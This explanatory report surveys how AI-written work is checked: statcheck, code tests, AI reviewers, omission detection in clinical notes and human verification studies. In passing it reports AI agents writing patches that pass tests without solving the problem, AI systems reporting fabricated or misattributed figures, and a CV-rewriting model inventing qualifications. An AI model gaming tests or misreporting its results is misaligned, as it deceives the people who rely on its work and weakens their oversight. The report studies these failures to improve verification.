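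Statcheck checks p-values automatically, as its co-developer explains in Nuijten and Polanin (2020). It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, in the result "t(30) = 1.96, p = .059", the 1.96 could have been rounded from anything between 1.955 and 1.965, which corresponds to p-values between 0.0587 and 0.0600. The printed value lies in that range, so statcheck accepts it. If the article had printed .049, statcheck would have reported a "gross inconsistency", because the error makes a nonsignificant result look significant.

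Statcheck's developers compared it with careful manual checks in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). The test set had 1,120 results from 48 articles, but statcheck could read only 685 of them. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reproduces the counts and adds a version in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, finds the numbers and ordinary code recalculates the p-value.

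| Version | Results it found | Recall on those | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statcheck, standard setting | 61% | 100% | 4.0% | 57% |
| Statcheck, allowing for one-tailed tests | 61% | 85% | 2.9% | 60% |
| With a language model as reader | 93% | 98% | 1.5% | 83% |

A one-tailed test looks for an effect in only one direction, which usually halves the p-value. In the second setting, statcheck accepts a p-value that would be right for such a test if words such as "one-tailed" occur anywhere in the article. This removed seven false alarms but made statcheck miss five real errors.

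Of the standard setting's 26 false alarms, 18 are debatable. Seven were for p-values printed as exactly zero, which is impossible, and 11 were for results where researchers had adjusted one number but not the others. Counting these 18 as real errors raises precision from 57% to 87%. Nuijten and Polanin acknowledge that statcheck also flags p-values that researchers have multiplied to allow for running many tests.

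The recall figures leave out the 435 results that statcheck never read. If errors are as common among them as among the results it read, the standard setting catches about 61% of all errors and the other setting about 52%. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that even a small departure from the standard format can make statcheck skip a result. For example, it skips "t(12)=1.2; p=.34" because of the semicolon. Skipped results don't appear in the output, so a user can easily mistake a short list of flags for a sign that the article has few errors. Böschen developed a competing tool, but anyone can reproduce the examples.

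The language model reduced this problem because it can recognise a result in almost any format. The comparison with the original statcheck isn't entirely fair, since Pleunes dropped eight articles whose results were in tables missing from the web versions. Even so, the AI version found 805 results in the remaining 40 articles, more than the original found in all 48.

Pleunes also tried to automate GRIM, using a larger model, GPT-4o, but the results were much worse. On 30 articles with suitable data, the program raised 104 flags, of which only 20 matched errors that Brown and Heathers had marked. It missed the other 41 of their 61, more than half of them in tables. Their marks were incomplete, so a few of the other flags may have been right. Finding the right numbers is harder for GRIM than for statcheck, because the numbers for a p-value are side by side, while an average and its sample size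 may be paragraphs apart. The model also has to determine whether people answered in whole numbers. In both programs, most of the errors came from reading the text rather than from the arithmetic.

### Tests and other checks on code

Code and spreadsheets are easier to check than prose in that a program can run them or read their formulas directly. There are four common kinds of check.

A *test* runs the code on an input for which the right answer is known. A test of code that calculates growth might supply 40 and 50 and require 25%. Code that divides by the new value instead of the old one would return 20% and fail. But if the test supplied 40 and 40, both the right and the wrong code would return 0% and pass.

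A *type check* examines what kind of data each part of the code handles. It can stop a program from adding the number 1,200 to the text "1,200", but it normally won't catch dollars being added to euros, because both are just numbers.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. An analyser can follow the possible paths through a revenue growth calculation and warn that it will divide by zero for a company that started with no revenue. If another part of the system already excludes such companies, the warning is a false alarm.

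A *formula audit* applies the same idea to spreadsheets by looking for a formula that differs from its neighbours, a typed number in a column of formulas, or a total that omits the last row. In one of the nine articles that Brown and Heathers followed up, an Excel formula covered the wrong cells, so the calculation for one group included the previous group's average and standard deviation as if they were two more participants.

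Most evidence on how often faulty AI-written code passes its tests comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported by users of open-source software. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and the patch counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. Software researchers call a wrong patch that passes every test an "overfitting patch", according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025).

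*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of incorrect patches that passed the tests. One examined 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. The other examined only patches from three AI systems that had passed, and found that an average of 7.8% were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents could pass without solving the problem in 5.3% of the tasks in one part of SWE-bench and 7.7% in another. In one example, the code had to handle missing data in two columns, but the test covered only the case where both columns had gaps, so an incorrect patch passed.

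The share of faulty patches that pass the tests also depends on how good the AI system is, so none of these percentages measures it. Suppose that 7.8% of passing patches are wrong, and that every failing patch is wrong too. If a system passes on 60 of 100 tasks, it has written about 45 faulty patches, and the tests miss about five of them. If a better system passes on 90, it has written about 17 faulty patches, and the tests miss about seven. The tests catch a smaller share of the better system's faulty patches, even though it writes far fewer of them.

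Stricter tests catch more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks and examined 100 AI-written patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had incorrect logic, and another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones. However, for 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%), the stricter tests required details specific to the project's own solution, so they could reject a correct patch that solved the problem another way. The share of correct patches rejected could be higher or lower than 10.6%.

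### Correct arithmetic on the wrong figure

Recalculation shows that a result follows from its inputs, but the inputs can still come from the wrong place, as in draft B of the balance sheet. This seems to be a common way for AI systems to get numbers wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the files of the AI agents that had run the experiments and written the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

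Searching the files for each number is a poor check, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, a recall of 5% to 13% for this type of error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the matching result, and tests whether nearby values would fit the sentence just as well. It confirmed 85 numbers, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them came from the right source. But it left most numbers unconfirmed, and the annotators could trace most of those too, so treating every unconfirmed number as an error would give the reviewer many false alarms. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

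*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires an AI system to write a "recipe" for each number it reports, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and compares the result with the text. If the text gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the program reports the conflict and supplies the calculated value. The recipe must read data files that have not changed since the writing began. It may not contain the printed number, so the AI system can't get an error past the check by copying it into the recipe.

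To test the method, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had AI systems revise the papers. When the program ran automatically at every edit, none of the planted errors remained. When the main AI system could choose whether to run it, as many errors remained as with no check. A firm that wants its figures recalculated is therefore better off making the step automatic than leaving it to the AI system's judgement.

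A recipe can still calculate the wrong thing. In one case Nguyen and Bagci describe, the recipe counts 14 data series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones. The check passes because the code runs and the numbers match. Each recipe includes a one-line description of what it calculates, which a reviewer can compare with the sentence. The same comparison would reveal a growth rate that uses calendar years for one company and financial years for another, or a "profit" that is before tax in one column and after tax in the next. The reviewer needs to know what each number is supposed to measure, but does not need to redo the sums.

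## AI reviewers that read the whole document for faults

A draft can pass every check described so far and still mislead the client, for example because the summary contradicts a table ten pages later or the method can't answer the client's question. An AI reviewer reads the whole draft to look for such faults. Its comments usually quote a passage and explain the problem.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, describe a review comment on a paper that called a training method "not useful" for one type of task, although its own results showed the method ahead on three of seven such tasks. A program that checks single claims against outside sources would not normally compare those two passages. Another comment pointed out that a table gave no measure of random variation, so the improvements it showed might be due to chance.

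### From a single prompt to a panel of reviewers

The simplest AI reviewer is one prompt with the document attached. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tried both a one-sentence prompt asking for a journal referee's report and a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions on what to check.

OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that Nguyen and colleagues tested and also run as a public website, reads a paper in several passes:

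1. It splits the paper into passages of roughly equal length.
2. A model checks each passage against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far.
3. A separate call adds anything new in the passage to the summary.
4. After the last passage, a final call removes duplicates and merges comments about the same problem.

With the summary, the model can detect that a symbol has changed meaning between page 3 and page 12. But it can miss a contradiction if the summary left out the earlier statement.

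Other systems divide the work among specialized parts. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which has one module that reads the cited papers, one that checks equations with algebra software, one that runs code on the numbers, and a group of models that look for everything else.

Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, imitated a conference's programme committee. Wu's tool chooses ten of 200 AI reviewer profiles to suit the paper, each with its own specialism and style. The ten work separately and write 94 comments on average. The program merges comments with similar meanings into about 29 groups and ranks the groups by this score:

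score = *n* × (average severity + highest severity) / 2

Here *n* is the number of reviewers who raised the point, and severity is 3 for a major problem, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. The ranking saves reading time, since the top ten groups contained 56% of the human reviewers' concerns that the tool had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups picked at random. But a minor complaint from four reviewers, which scores 4, ranks above a major error that only one noticed, which scores 3. A person who stops reading early could therefore miss the more serious point.

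Some systems also use a second model to check the first one's comments. In Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues' *To Err Is Human* (2025), one call to GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second call rechecks each reported mistake and discards those it classifies as unfounded. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a similar step at the AAAI conference, where a second model looked for problems in the conference's AI-written reviews.

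### How many planted errors they catch

Four studies planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many the AI reviewers found. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested general models and two commercial tools on psychology papers. The table's last column gives the share of flags from the system with the highest recall that were judged wrong.

| Study | Planted errors | Best recall | Lowest recall | Flags judged wrong |
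|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in 10 psychology papers | 71% | 30% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in 24 papers from eight fields | 72% | 12% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in 15 astrophysics papers | 71% | 1% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in 15 machine-learning papers | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in copies of 5 machine-learning papers | 60% | One system only | 17%, on other papers |

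Three of the best results are close to 70%, but AI reviewers may catch a different share of the errors in an ordinary report. Litvak replaced the first set of errors with subtler ones because the models quickly reached the maximum score. Litvak's 71% therefore depends partly on how hard Litvak made the test. Some planted errors may also not be errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

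The share of errors caught varied widely by model. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. The long prompt raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or any newer model, so current systems may do better.

Reading in passages also helped GPT-5.5, which caught 60% of the errors Nguyen and colleagues planted when it reviewed each paper in one go and 72% inside OpenAIReview. The gain was largest for flawed experiments (67% to 85%) and false claims (67% to 83%). For small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign, recall rose only from 46% to 47%. By contrast, Bianchi and colleagues' checker did best on formulas, at 67%, and worse on mistakes in the text, at 56%. The planted errors differ too much between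 the studies to show which type is hardest to catch.

Specialist modules helped when they supplied something the model lacked. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could access the same online papers but never opened one, whereas Skepthical was required to open them. Nguyen and Bagci similarly found that a check of figures worked when it ran automatically and failed when the AI system could skip it. Skepthical had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned that literature. A shorter version of the long prompt brought GPT-5.5 alone to 69% on astrophysics and 76% on machine learning, within two points of Skepthical on both.

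High recall also meant more comments to read. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors but wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, wrote about 12 per paper and caught 30 errors. It caught only 27% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test. A tool that reports only its most important comments will score poorly in any test that counts every planted error, though a busy reviewer may prefer it.

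Different models caught different errors. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100, and six models together raised recall in Nguyen and colleagues' study from 72% to 83%. Running the same model three times, by contrast, found nothing extra in Litvak's test. ("How automated checks and human review work together" explains the arithmetic of pooling checks.)

### How many of the comments are right

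Planted errors can't be used to check whether an AI reviewer's other comments are correct, because the original papers have flaws of their own, so someone has to judge each of those comments.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags their tool had raised in 60 published machine-learning papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect results or mislead a reader. Because the researchers judged their own tool's flags and chose papers in which it had reported at least one serious mistake, precision might differ with other judges or papers.

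Zubeldia and colleagues ran each reviewer on copies of the papers without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the astrophysics papers, and the study counts three of them (2.8%) as clearly wrong. It calls this the false-positive rate, a term that usually means the share of correct passages that are flagged. The true share of wrong flags is probably higher, because software judged the flags and Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematics flags were wrong. Mathematics flags were the least reliable overall. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were wrong on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers.

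*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) is the most careful assessment of AI comments. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, without relying on the journals' decisions. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, each limited to five comments per paper. The AI comments were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst-rated. The scientists rated the AI reviewers' correct comments as more significant than those of the best-rated human reviewer. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect comments came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor problems.

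Studies that compare AI comments with human ones report very different levels of overlap, but they also use different methods. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human (26%). Wu's tool raised 85% of the human points on 20 computer-architecture submissions, and 96% of those that Wu's program classed as major. However, it made about 94 comments per paper, compared with at most five in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues. Wu also counted partial matches, in which the AI comment took a related angle on the same issue. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments in Wu's study and judged the matches.

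About 29 of the AI comments on each paper in Wu's study matched nothing a human had written. Wu calls these false alarms, but 82% of such comments were correct in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study. The human reviewers may also have concentrated on other matters. In Nguyen and colleagues' collection of comments on conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI reviewers had read only the first ten pages of each paper and mostly commented on details.

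### When the document itself is AI-written

All these studies used papers written by people as a stand-in for AI-generated work. The planted errors were small changes to otherwise sound work, so they often contradicted other parts of the paper. A model that invents a result may describe it consistently in the summary, the table and the conclusion, leaving no contradiction for a reviewer to find. An AI reviewer may also be wrong about the same facts as the model that wrote the draft.

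The little evidence from AI-written papers is discouraging. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also cites Luo and colleagues, who tested whether audits could detect hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate on a balanced set of cases, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits also included records of how the AI system had done the work.

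Some papers report experiments that remove parts of a system one at a time to see which ones matter. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that if an AI had made up all the results of such experiments, a reviewer with only the text could not tell. A firm that wants an AI reviewer to check an analysis should therefore supply the data, code and logs along with the report.

An AI reviewer's overall verdict deserves even less trust than its comments. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI agents, and more than half of those 10 contained fabricated or unsupported claims. In another test it cites, changes that undermined a paper's soundness affected automated reviewers' scores no more than superficial edits did.

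### Why omissions escape

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every AI system, and all seven were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and excluded data. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked about them.

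AI reviewers are worse at noticing missing content than wrong content, because the text left after an omission reads normally. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers that researchers had added, but only 10% to 15% of the right answers that researchers had removed. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both an original text and a copy with parts removed, and they still did poorly at listing the missing parts, which a simple program could have found by comparing the two.

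The fullest study of omissions concerns AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge read each note with the transcript. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would score 50%.

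Fox and colleagues tried to improve the judge by telling it to check for completeness, asking it eight times and combining the answers, changing the wording, and having an optimisation program rewrite the prompt. Most of these changes raised or lowered how often the judge flagged notes overall, but didn't make it much better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. The first is a pipeline of three models. One lists the facts without access to the note, another removes doubtful ones and grades the rest by importance, and the third marks each fact as present or absent in the note. The pipeline flags any note that lacks a critical fact. The second is a single prompt with the same instructions and enough computing time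 to follow them.

The table compares these with other designs. The last column assumes that 15% of notes have an omission, roughly the share the same team found in an audit of 565 real notes.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole note, eight answers combined | 8% | 7% | 18% |
| Yes or no for the whole note, eight answers combined | 42% | 32% | 19% |
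| Checklist of about 25 items made from the transcript | 68% | 51% | 19% |
| About 62 facts, flagging the note if any is missing | 99% | 99% | 15% |
| Pipeline, flagging only critical facts | 25% | 3% | 62% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 37% | 6% | 51% |

The first four methods have a precision of 15% to 19%, hardly better than picking notes at random. The last two are much better, but they still miss most omissions. The single prompt costs about five cents per note but returns only a score, while the pipeline costs 45 cents and identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so the doctor knows what to look for.

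When Fox and colleagues gave the pipeline's list of facts to an ordinary judge but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. An overall score hides a single omission, because a note with 37 of 38 facts looks almost complete.

When a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. These faults are milder because a doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, though one who looks only under "Examination" will not.

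The rates also changed on real notes. The pipeline flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those without one, which would reduce precision to about 29% at the same base rate. Some of the extra flags may be right, because the real notes counted as clean had not passed such a strict test of completeness. Still, a clinic would need to test the method on its own notes before relying on the rates in the table. Fox and colleagues' company runs AI judges commercially, but the study reports a poor result for the company's own production judge, which ranked omission pairs correctly only 52% of the time.

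### Whether finding an omission means redoing the work

In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that no review of a finished document can reliably find what is missing. A lawyer can look up a citation in a brief and find that it is false. But if the brief leaves out a decision that the court must follow, nothing in the text points to it. Williams concludes that "the only way to find it is to redo the work" the AI tool was supposed to do. New York's rules ask lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but if Williams is right, careful reading isn't enough to find omissions reliably.

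A reviewer can notice that content is missing without redoing the work if every document of that type needs it. For example, a reviewer with a list of required disclosures could have noticed that Litvak's altered paper never said whether it reported all its measures. Sometimes the document itself shows what is missing, as when PwC's report promoted Citizen Pulse without defining it. None of these studies measured what share of omissions a fixed list of required contents catches.

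Williams is sceptical of checklists because organisations use them in place of evidence that a check works. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output, but one of them filed hallucinated material anyway. Williams's objection is a good one against an item such as "output verified", which a person can tick without doing any specific check. It is weaker against "states all known drug allergies", because anyone can compare the answer with the note.

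When the missing content comes from a known source, the reviewer has to repeat part of the work. Fox and colleagues' pipeline rereads the transcript and makes its own list of facts, but it doesn't write a second note. This supports a weaker version of Williams's argument, in which a person or program must go back to the source independently but may need to do far less work than redoing the whole job.

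Deciding what belongs on the list of required contents is harder. When Fox and colleagues also counted missing facts of secondary importance, the pipeline's recall rose from 25% to 59%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 36%, because good notes leave out many such facts. Similarly, nearly every consultant's report would fail if the list included everything the client might want.

Williams's argument is strongest when no list or single source contains the answer. One New York judge described "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore decisions binding on the court. A checklist can include the question of whether a brief cites the binding decisions, but a reviewer can answer it only by doing legal research. Similarly, a reviewer would have to survey the market to notice that a market report leaves out an important competitor.

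One option Williams gives lawyers is to use AI only for the parts of a task they can verify. A lawyer could do the research first, or check it separately, and then have AI write the brief from an approved list of decisions. The research still takes time, but a program can check the finished brief for each decision on the list.

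## How people check claims against sources, and what they miss

After the automated checks, a person opens the sources and decides which claims to keep. People catch most obvious errors if the source is short and in front of them, but they often miss small changes of meaning. What the software displays beside a false claim can also make them more likely to accept it.

### Tracing one claim to its source

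Suppose a job applicant's CV lists "basic knowledge of SQL", a language for querying databases. An AI tool rewrites the CV for a job that requires SQL and changes the phrase to "knowledge of SQL". A reviewer could check that line in six steps.

1. Choose the claim. The reviewer takes one statement at a time, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The employer wants SQL, so this line matters more than the applicant's hobbies.
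2. Open the cited passage. The reviewer goes to the source itself, here the original CV, and not to a summary of it.
3. Compare the details. Names, numbers and dates usually either match or don't. Scope takes more thought, because a source about one city may not support a claim about the whole country. Qualifiers are words that limit a claim, such as "basic", "up to" or "in some patients". Here, "basic" has disappeared.
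4. Read the surrounding text. A heading, a footnote or the next sentence can change what a passage means. If the SQL line comes under the heading "Courses in progress", the applicant may not have finished learning even the basics.
5. Check the source's version and authority. The applicant may have sent a newer CV after a year of working with databases, in which case "basic" is out of date. A CV is also only the applicant's own account, so an employer who needs proof would ask for a certificate or set a test.
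6. Record the verdict. The reviewer marks the claim "overstated", copies the original phrase beside it and restores "basic". The note saves the next person from repeating the search.

A dropped qualifier is easy to miss in the third step because every word of "knowledge of SQL" also appears in the original, so a reviewer who looks for each word of the draft in the source will find them all. To catch a one-word omission like this (see "AI reviewers that read the whole document for faults"), the reviewer also has to check that each limiting word in the source appears in the draft.

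A changed qualifier is easier to see but can be more dangerous. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on AI summaries of patients' records. One summary described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

### Full document, short passages or an AI explanation

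Software can save reviewers time by showing them the evidence for a claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested how the form of that evidence affects reviewers' judgement. They recruited 162 American adults online to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, with five details per article, such as the study's location and main finding. The model had extracted all 15 details correctly, so the researchers had to ask for "plausible but incorrect answers". On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

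Three groups of 54 participants each saw a different kind of evidence. The first group could read and search the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
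| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted, right or wrong | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the rows above them, given that 30% of the answers were wrong:

share of wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − judgements right + 30%) / 60%

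For the AI explanations, this gives (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) / 60, or about 60%. Recall was therefore about 40% with explanations, 74% with the full article and 81% with passages.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a firm that measured only accuracy might choose the explanations because they are fastest. On ordinary work, explanations would probably look even better by that measure. If 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, readers of explanations would judge about 95% of the claims correctly, compared with 90% for readers of the full article. But readers of explanations would miss about 30 of the 50 errors, while readers of the full article would miss about 13. Readers of passages would miss only about ten, but they would also reject about 150 correct claims.

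The explanations did so much harm partly because the prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. But participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check.

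Participants given explanations were also given a conclusion, while those given passages had to reach their own. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that people benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision. Participants who saw explanations didn't report trusting them more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they did report more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among participants given the full article. Asking reviewers whether they trust an explanation therefore wouldn't show how it affects them.

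The kind of evidence people saw made no clear difference to their accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people who read the full article did significantly better than those who read explanations. Passages may omit part of what a summary draws on, and people who saw passages seem to have rejected some answers because they couldn't confirm them. Passages therefore work for checking single facts, but a reviewer checking a summary should have the whole document.

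These results come from members of the public reading short articles, and professionals with a stake in the work may be more careful. But the researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened the evidence, and some office reviewers will approve a claim without opening it. Some of the planted errors were obvious to anyone who looked, such as Alberta in place of Scotland. People may do worse on natural errors, as the trained annotators of the TRIVIA+ test did.

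Reading full documents is slow. At 45.8 seconds per claim, checking a report with 500 claims would take more than six hours, and a consultant's sources are often much longer than a news article. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox" in legal work, where checking an AI tool's output can use up most of the time the tool saved. The law firm's policy in the *Withers* case did not specify how much verification a given task needed.

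### A reviewer with a list of true claims

In CSIRO's experiment, people could only accept or reject a short answer. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) measured what happens when a reviewer corrects a whole document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten made-up CVs for two job advertisements each, three times per advertisement, producing 60 versions. Takano then corrected these by hand, using one list of every true claim in the original CV and another of plausible qualifications the candidate did not have.

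Takano checked the text in a fixed order: numbers, credentials, qualifiers, tools and skills, boundaries between fields of work, gaps and finally the requirements in the advertisement. Takano limited each session to about two and a half hours and could use AI to look up a term but not to judge the text. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted the unsupported or altered claims before and after the review.

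| Type of error | Before review | After review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Qualification on the list of those the candidate lacks | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new, unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |
| Total | 413 | 169 | 59% |

The average number of errors per CV fell from 6.88 to 2.82, and three quarters of the corrected CVs still contained at least one error. Takano had a complete list of true claims and a set procedure, which are better conditions than most reviewers have, but still left nearly half of the dropped qualifiers uncorrected.

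The invented identities were easy to recognise because the original CVs deliberately had no names. But there were only six invented identities, and a reviewer who catches 60% of such errors on average would have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

Review was best at removing invented qualifications that matched the job advertisement. Each advertisement included one requirement that the candidate did not meet. Before the review, 47% of the CVs implied that the candidate met it, and afterwards about 2% (one in 57) did. Takano suggests that this is because the last step of the review was to check the requirements one by one. Qualifiers also had their own step, but a reviewer has to look for them in every line of the CV, whereas the requirements are a short list.

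Takano also tried to prevent the errors by instructing the model, for a separate batch of 60 CVs, not to add unsupported facts, strengthen qualifiers or reinterpret experience from one field as experience in another. These CVs averaged 0.92 errors each, 86% fewer than the 6.80 under the ordinary prompt. No qualifiers were missing, but half of the CVs still contained an unsupported claim.

A few lines of instructions left fewer errors than careful human review. Even so, Takano argues for using both, partly because the reviewer removed every invented identity. The paper calls this a guarantee that no prompt achieved, but the CVs written under the stricter prompt had no invented identities either. Combining the two methods is still reasonable, because each left errors that the other might catch, but Takano did not test the combination.

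All the results on human review come from one person, who also ran the study, so they do not show how much reviewers differ. The counts also depend on Gemini. Takano compared its verdicts with a manual check of 20 CVs, and the two agreed in 17 cases on whether the CV contained any unsupported claim. After a second look at the other three, Takano concluded that Gemini had been right about 18 of the 20. The comparison did not cover the number of errors in each CV. All three disagreements were about whether wording was an acceptable rephrasing or an embellishment, so some of the 111 new claims that survived review may be phrases Takano had read and considered fair.

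Better models may not solve the problem. Under the ordinary prompt, the newer Claude Fable 5 invented no identities, but 18 of its 20 CVs contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 4.65 per CV.

### Catch rates among professionals

Few researchers seem to have given professionals AI drafts with a known number of errors and counted how many the professionals found. The closest studies come from medicine, and their results vary widely with the type of error.

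*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists looked for errors that the researchers had planted in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and a group of less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds. The errors included spelling mistakes, inserted or missing text, and confusions between left and right. A doctor can notice many of these from the text alone, so the same doctors might catch a smaller share of errors they could find only by checking a source.

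Human review also does well on notes produced by speech recognition, where it reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review article *For the record*. In Takano's study, the share of CVs with any error fell only from 96.7% to 75%. The two measures differ because Takano also counted minor errors, but the type of error probably matters too. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a false claim written by AI can still read well. *For the record* also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note that newer tools had drafted from a conversation between doctor and patient.

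There is hardly any evidence on how often lawyers catch errors in AI drafts. Williams notes that studies of legal AI tools measure how often the tools make errors, but not how likely a lawyer is to notice them. Williams expects lawyers to spot an invented case more easily than a real case that the draft misinterprets. There seem to be no catch rates for auditors and editors who check AI drafts.

### Accepting a wrong answer with the evidence in view

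*Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the available evidence should have led a person to reject it. It affects experts too. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

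| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion seems to have changed how these doctors interpreted the mammogram, even though they had it in front of them. The AI system was imaginary and wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product.

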